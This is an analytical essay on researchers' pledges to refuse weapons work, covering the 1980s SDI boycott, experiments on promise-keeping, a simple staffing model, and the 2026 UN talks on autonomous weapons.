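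In *Open Letter to Congress*, Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) said that a defence able to make nuclear weapons obsolete was "not feasible in the foreseeable future", and that a partial one would escalate the arms race. They asked Congress to limit SDI to "a scale appropriate to exploratory research". They did not promise to refuse any work or ask Congress to end the programme. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, said the aim was to keep SDI a research programme, which the administration claimed it was.

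Physics Today explained why laboratory staff had not copied the university pledge. They usually have little control over where their money comes from, so for some of them a promise to refuse SDI funds might have amounted to a promise to resign. A professor who turned down an SDI grant lost some equipment or a student's salary but kept their job and could apply elsewhere for funding, whereas an engineer assigned to an SDI project could not decline the funding and keep working on it.

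Signing may have felt risky even though the letter committed signers to nothing. Six of the fourteen sponsors were listed by their former posts. The sponsors assured potential signers that they would try to stop anyone from attributing views to signers beyond those in the text. The form stated that signers spoke for themselves and not for their institutions.

More than 1,600 scientists had signed the letter by the time it went to lawmakers on 19 June 1986, and many of them were working on SDI research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*. Joining the university pledge would have required these researchers to leave their projects. Unlike the professors, they could tell Congress that people inside the programme also doubted its main goal.

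### Whether the refusals influenced Congress

The organisers of the university pledge wanted to change minds in Washington, so its effect on Congress is a fairer measure of success than the number of grants universities turned down. There is some evidence that SDI officials noticed the pledge. Worden said they were aware of the many signatures and of the physicists' "strong feelings". Two officials due to address the evening session at the American Physical Society's 1986 meeting did not appear, and Worden said the session had looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI".

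The public was harder to persuade. In January 1985, before the campaign began, a CBS News/New York Times poll found that 62% of Americans thought a system like SDI could work and 23% thought it could not. By November the figures were 58% and 27%. This small shift was in the direction the signers wanted, but it may be only sampling error, and people had heard many other criticisms of SDI that year.

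The pledge made it harder for officials to claim that scientists were united behind them. Supporters of SDI formed their own group, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, but it had only about 100 members by October 1986, when the pledge had nearly 7,000 signers. The group's spokesman claimed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'* that the vast majority of scientists were "either pro or neutral". Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that 57% of those who voted in a later American Mathematical Society ballot backed a resolution to lend SDI no support. The resolution applied to people representing the society, so individual mathematicians could still apply for grants.

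Support for SDI in Congress weakened, but people at the time had a more direct explanation. Scribner argued in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* (1987) that studies by respected experts had damaged the programme's technical credibility, and that many members of Congress knew it. Aides to three Democratic senators had interviewed more than 75 people involved in SDI work and found nothing to justify official claims of "genuine breakthroughs".

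Historians have not settled how much the boycott added to this. *Discursive Choices*, Rebecca Slayton's study of it as a social movement, argues that the scientists challenged the way the military and universities did research together, while presenting themselves in ways that fitted the institutions they worked in. That argument is about universities and doesn't show whether the boycott lost SDI any votes. The signatures may have made lawmakers readier to believe the technical studies, but the letter from laboratory scientists who had not refused any work could have had the same effect.

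## What holds signatories to a promise when they work for competitors

Professors could refuse SDI money without losing their jobs, and outsiders could in principle have checked who took it. A researcher at an AI company who has promised not to support lethal autonomous weapons could lose their job for refusing such work, and outsiders have no comparable way to check whether they kept the promise.

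None of the physicists' or technology workers' pledges set a penalty for breaking them, so signers have to rely on their consciences, concern for their reputations, and the opinions of their colleagues.

Colleagues probably do most to hold signatories to a promise when they share a building. At Princeton in 1985, a physicist who took SDI money would have passed colleagues who had signed the pledge in the corridor every day. A DeepMind researcher who joins a drone maker no longer works with the people who remember the promise, and may not be free to tell them what the new job involves. Competition makes this worse because each firm has commercial reasons to hide its projects from its rivals' staff.

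Signers take their conscience with them when they change employers, but it is easier to satisfy when the pledge's terms are vague. An engineer who decides that "support" doesn't cover improving a general-purpose model can stay in the job without feeling that they broke their word. Time also makes conscience easier to satisfy. Someone who signed as an intern in 2018 may now have a family to provide for and a different view of what democracies need to defend themselves.

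Pay and promotion also discourage refusal. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites a New York Times report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. A considerate manager might let an objector change projects, but if a military contract covers the company's main model, the objector has to give up the most important work at the company.

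High salaries are also a sign that AI researchers are scarce, which ought to make refusing safer. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis advising researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose results they disagreed with, because there weren't enough researchers to go around. Belfield attributes the successes of AI activism up to 2019 largely to this scarcity and to a coherent shared culture. But leaving only helps if researchers have somewhere better to go. By 2025 the leading American laboratories all had military customers, and *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) noted some evidence that staff were resisting military work less than before.

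### Experiments on promises that cost money

Economists have tested whether people keep a promise when they could earn more by breaking it. For *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) had 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchange short messages in pairs at separate computers. The computer then chose one student in each pair, who could either keep €14 and leave the partner nothing, or take €10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of €12. Keeping a promise to share therefore meant giving up €4. About four in five students made such a promise.

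Vanberg wanted to know whether people care about keeping their own word or only about not disappointing someone who expects good treatment. After the students exchanged messages, the computer gave half of the deciding students a new partner. They knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier messages. The partners did not know, so a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else would expect just as much as the old one.

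Students who had promised to share did so 73% of the time with their original partner, but only 54% of the time with a new partner who had received the promise from someone else. The computer randomly chose which pairs to switch, so differences in character between the two groups probably don't explain the gap. These students seem to have cared about keeping their own promises. They also kept them when they could have hidden breaking them, since a partner who received nothing couldn't tell a broken promise from bad luck.

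The promise had a limited effect, though. Students who had promised nothing still shared with their original partner 52% of the time, and about a quarter of those who had made a clear promise broke it within minutes for €4.

The result may also depend on how the players communicate. In 2019 experimenters in Rome repeated the switch in a game where only the person who would later decide whether to share could send messages, and the partner first had to choose whether to trust them. Those who had promised to share did so 74% of the time with their own partner and 70% of the time with a new partner who had been promised the same by someone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They shared 59% of the time with a new partner who had received no promise. People in this game seem to have responded to what their partner expected, even when someone else had made the promise.

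A public pledge is more like the one-way message in Rome than the conversation in Jena, because the signer addresses the public and no particular person replies. If people's expectations hold the signer to the pledge, it will weaken as they forget about it, and reminding them will help. Alexander Turner did this in 2026 by drawing attention to Jeff Dean's signature.

Contestants on the British television show *Golden Balls* had far more money at stake than the students. At the end of each episode, two finalists talked and then secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, each got half; if only one stole, that finalist took everything; and if both stole, neither got anything. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) examined the choices of 574 finalists over jackpots that averaged more than $20,000 and reached about $175,000. They found that 53% of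 finalists chose to split. The share was higher for small jackpots and levelled off at about 45% for medium and large ones.

Roughly half of the finalists were willing to take a stranger's share in front of a national audience. Concern for their reputation evidently did not stop all of them, although the audience may have regarded stealing as part of the game. Finalists who promised to split were much more likely to do it, but this doesn't show that the promise changed their minds, since people who already intend to split have good reason to say so.

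Van den Assem and colleagues also mention an earlier analysis of a similar Dutch show, which found that contestants who volunteered a promise were more likely to cooperate, but those who promised at the host's request were not. If this applies to refusal pledges, a text that researchers write themselves, as the Göttingen physicists did, may be a better guide to their conduct than a form that a campaign sends them.

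*Malleable Lies*, another study of a high-stakes television game, found that contestants who made conditional or implicit statements about cooperating were less likely to cooperate. It suggests this is because people who plan to defect but dislike lying choose words they can later interpret as true.

This is weak evidence against the 2018 signers. The Future of Life Institute offered everyone the same text, so the signers didn't choose the word "support" to leave themselves a way out, even if some later found it useful. The finding is more relevant to companies, which negotiate their own wording. Google's "should not" clause on autonomous weapons is malleable in this sense, but the Pentagon also had a say in the wording, so we can't infer Google's intent from it.

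We can't infer from these experiments that 73% of signers will keep a pledge. The players knew exactly what would break their promise, and they faced the choice almost at once. A signer may face it years later, in a case that lawyers could argue about, and then has to make it again every working day. Keeping the pledge may mean giving up a career rather than €4 or a windfall. On the other hand, the students had no cause to defend, while many signers believe that the weapons are deeply wrong and have said so under their own names, which could make them far more stubborn. At most, the experiments support the conclusion that promising can have some influence of its own, and that a substantial minority will break even a clear and recent promise.

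### How many people would have to refuse

Even if every signer kept the promise, an employer might find enough other people. Suppose N people can do a job, a share s of them signs a refusal pledge, and a share k of the signers keeps it. The number still available is

N(1 − sk)

In an invented example, 2,000 engineers could do the work and 60% of them sign the pledge. If every signer keeps it, 800 engineers remain available, which is twenty for each place on a project that needs 40. If signers keep it only as often as Vanberg's students kept their promises to their original partners, about 1,120 remain. The project would be short of staff only if more than 98% of the 2,000 signed and then refused.

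The result changes if the project needs 40 people with a skill that only 50 have. If the same 60% refused, only 20 would remain, and even eleven refusals would leave the project short. But a rare skill isn't sufficient by itself, because if the project needed only five of the 50, the remaining 20 would be plenty.

The formula treats everybody who hasn't signed as willing to do the work, so it underestimates how many would refuse. In the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, about 55% implied that they would avoid working on lethal autonomous weapons, and most of them had presumably signed nothing. The formula also leaves out an employer's ability to find more people by raising pay, or by training newcomers until 50 specialists become 500.

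Competition matters here because N includes people across the whole industry. If all the able engineers at one company refused, the customer could take the project to a rival. With a general-purpose model, the customer may not need any new engineers, because the model already exists. The outcome then depends on how many companies are willing to sell one. If eight companies can supply a suitable model and seven refuse, the customer can still buy from the eighth.

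This arithmetic supports Turner's view that a few scarce people matter more than hundreds of signatures. Losing 100 engineers from a pool of 2,000 changes almost nothing, but a project that needs 40 people can be stopped if eleven leave a pool of 50. It is less clear that Google's AI work depended this much on anyone. The company coped when Dean left in August, though a sudden departure in April might have been much more disruptive. A threat to leave could also have worked even if Google would have coped, provided that Sundar Pichai didn't want to take the risk.

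The retention offers that Turner worried would split a group of objectors would cost a company much more in total if the group were well above the minimum size. Turner imagined bonuses of $15 million. In the example with 50 specialists, if eleven refuse, the company has to win back only one, for $15 million. If 30 refuse, it has to win back 20, which would cost $300 million at the same price, more than the $200 million maximum value of each company's Pentagon contract in 2025.

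The company might not have to pay for all 20, though. If a few people accepted, others might lose heart, and k would fall even among those who had received no offer. Turner's coalition had only one member, so nobody could split it, but it also had no one else to fall back on when Dean didn't take up the plan.

*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* describes a pledge that would take effect only once enough colleagues had signed, but this remedy is untested. Knowing that others have committed may also help less than expected. On the game show *Golden Balls*, van den Assem and colleagues found little evidence that contestants were more likely to split the prize with an opponent who seemed likely to split it. The comparison is imperfect because a contestant profits directly by betraying a cooperative opponent, whereas a researcher who stays at work while others walk out may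 gain nothing from their absence. But a researcher who could get a departing colleague's job, or a $15 million bonus, is in much the same position as the contestant.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the five promises with the letter that Google and OpenAI employees signed in February 2026. The signers asked their employers to refuse but made no commitments themselves.

| Case | Was it clear when the promise applied? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Did it name one institution? | What happened |
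|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West German physicists, 1957 | Yes, for work on atomic weapons | Probably, in such a small field | None, because nobody asked them to do the work | No | West Germany built no bomb, mainly because its allies objected, but its army got access to American warheads |
| SDI boycott, from 1985 | Yes, for money from one office | Yes, by comparing grants with signatures | Lost research money | Yes, the SDI office | SDI spending at universities rose steeply |
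| Never Again, 2016 | For a religious registry, yes; for other data systems, often not | Rarely | Up to the signer's job | No employer, only the US government as the customer | No registry appeared, but companies kept selling data systems for immigration enforcement |
| KAIST boycott, 2018 | Yes, for any work with KAIST | Usually | A cancelled visit or a lost collaborator | Yes | KAIST gave the assurance within hours and continued its defence research |
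| 2018 pledge | For building a weapon, mostly; for general-purpose models, no | Rarely | Up to the signer's job | No | No clear breach is known among the few signers with a public record, but some of their employers sold models to the Pentagon |
| Employees' letter, 2026 | Not applicable | Not applicable | A risk of annoying the employer | It named two, Google and OpenAI | Both companies had agreements with the Pentagon within about two months |

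A clear promise is easier to keep, but the signers may still not achieve what they want. The SDI boycott was clear and easy to check, and many professors could afford to turn down the funding, yet others still took the money. The KAIST boycott had similar advantages, and KAIST responded within a day.

The difference may be how much the other side had to give up. KAIST only had to issue a statement, Konrad Adenauer only had to repeat what he had already told his allies, and Apple, Google and Uber only had to rule out a registry that nobody had asked them to build. But the SDI office would have had to give up university research it wanted, and Google and OpenAI would have had to turn away a large customer that had just punished a competitor for refusing.

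This pattern comes from six cases that are not a random sample. They are well known because famous people signed or because newspapers covered them. A pledge with forty signatures and no press coverage would be missing from the table, as would a company that quietly dropped a project because its engineers were likely to object. The cases also differ in several ways at once. KAIST was a single institution, the professors' demand was small, and they gave up little by boycotting it, so we can't tell which of these produced the quick answer. A physics department in 1985 is also not much like an AI company in 2026.

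### The argument that pledges lead to law

The best defence of these pledges is that experts who publicly renounce a technology help to stigmatise it, even if no project runs short of staff. Even a professor whom no arms maker would hire can add to the stigma. On this view, stigma makes the technology easier for governments to ban, and a ban binds every competitor, including those whose employees never signed. That largely removes the substitution problem, because an engineer who refuses no longer has to worry that a rival will legally do the same work.

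Experience at Google suggests why people would want a law rather than repeated protests. In a 2018 email quoted by Belfield, two employees circulating a letter against the company's censored search engine for China complained that relying on staff to fight each dubious project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

There is some evidence that AI researchers influenced diplomacy. Belfield credits the AI community with key roles in persuading arms-control groups to take up autonomous weapons and in both the start and later work of the UN process. Mass open letters were a key tactic, and other methods ranged from personal conversations with diplomats to viral videos. Belfield applies a theory about "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share beliefs about their subject and want the same policy. According to this theory, such networks are most persuasive while an issue is new and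 uncertain, before politicians have taken firm positions. AI researchers also had the advantage of understanding the technology and being able to get meetings with the people in charge.

But the UN process began too early for the pledge to have started it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in early 2013, and that year the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons, agreed to discuss the subject. The first big open letter came in 2015 and the pledge in 2018. Belfield's account of the campaign describes open letters and the KAIST boycott but does not mention the pledge. The account supports the claim that researchers helped put autonomous weapons on the agenda, but it does not show that they did so by promising to refuse work.

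Belfield thought in 2020 that the campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions at the same stage. One difficulty Belfield saw was that there would be no figures on civilian harm until armies used the weapons. Another was that the people who favoured working with armed forces might become the more united group.

The talks then moved slowly. The convention takes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in early September 2026 that US and Russian opposition made agreement on rules doubtful. An expert group adopted a heavily diluted report that month, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a campaigner for a treaty.

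Løvold writes that a clear majority at the November conference in Geneva initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Since Russia and the United States could each veto the result, the majority kept making concessions. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", though it no longer required the instrument to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

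States have therefore agreed to start developing rules, but they have not agreed that the rules will forbid anything or be binding. This is some progress, and the UN's disarmament chief called it a significant achievement, but it falls far short of the "strong international norms, regulations and laws" that the signers of the 2018 pledge wanted.

Nobody seems to have traced the decision to researchers' promises. ABC News describes pressure from Pope Leo XIV, humanitarian groups and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed the negotiations. Neither ABC News nor Løvold mentions the pledge. Both accounts include criticism of the outcome from Max Tegmark, who announced the pledge in 2018. He complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the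 14th year".

Two reports written at the end of a long conference can't rule out an influence that began years earlier. A diplomat from Vienna or Brasília may well have become interested in the subject because so many AI researchers were alarmed by it. But that diplomat could have learned of their alarm from the 2015 letter, which didn't commit them to anything. The pledge would have added something if governments found experts more convincing after seeing them give up work for their beliefs. An engineer who quietly turns down a recruiter keeps the promise, but only their signature on the pledge adds to the stigma.

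The two governments that resisted binding rules in Geneva are among those with the most to gain from these weapons. Stigma among researchers might eventually influence the US government, since many signers work for American companies and universities. So far, the government has shown more interest in finding suppliers that won't object.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Campaigners took this route to the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, and the United States has joined neither. If it also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the treaty would not stop the Pentagon from ordering them, and an engineer at an American company who objected would still have to decide whether to refuse.
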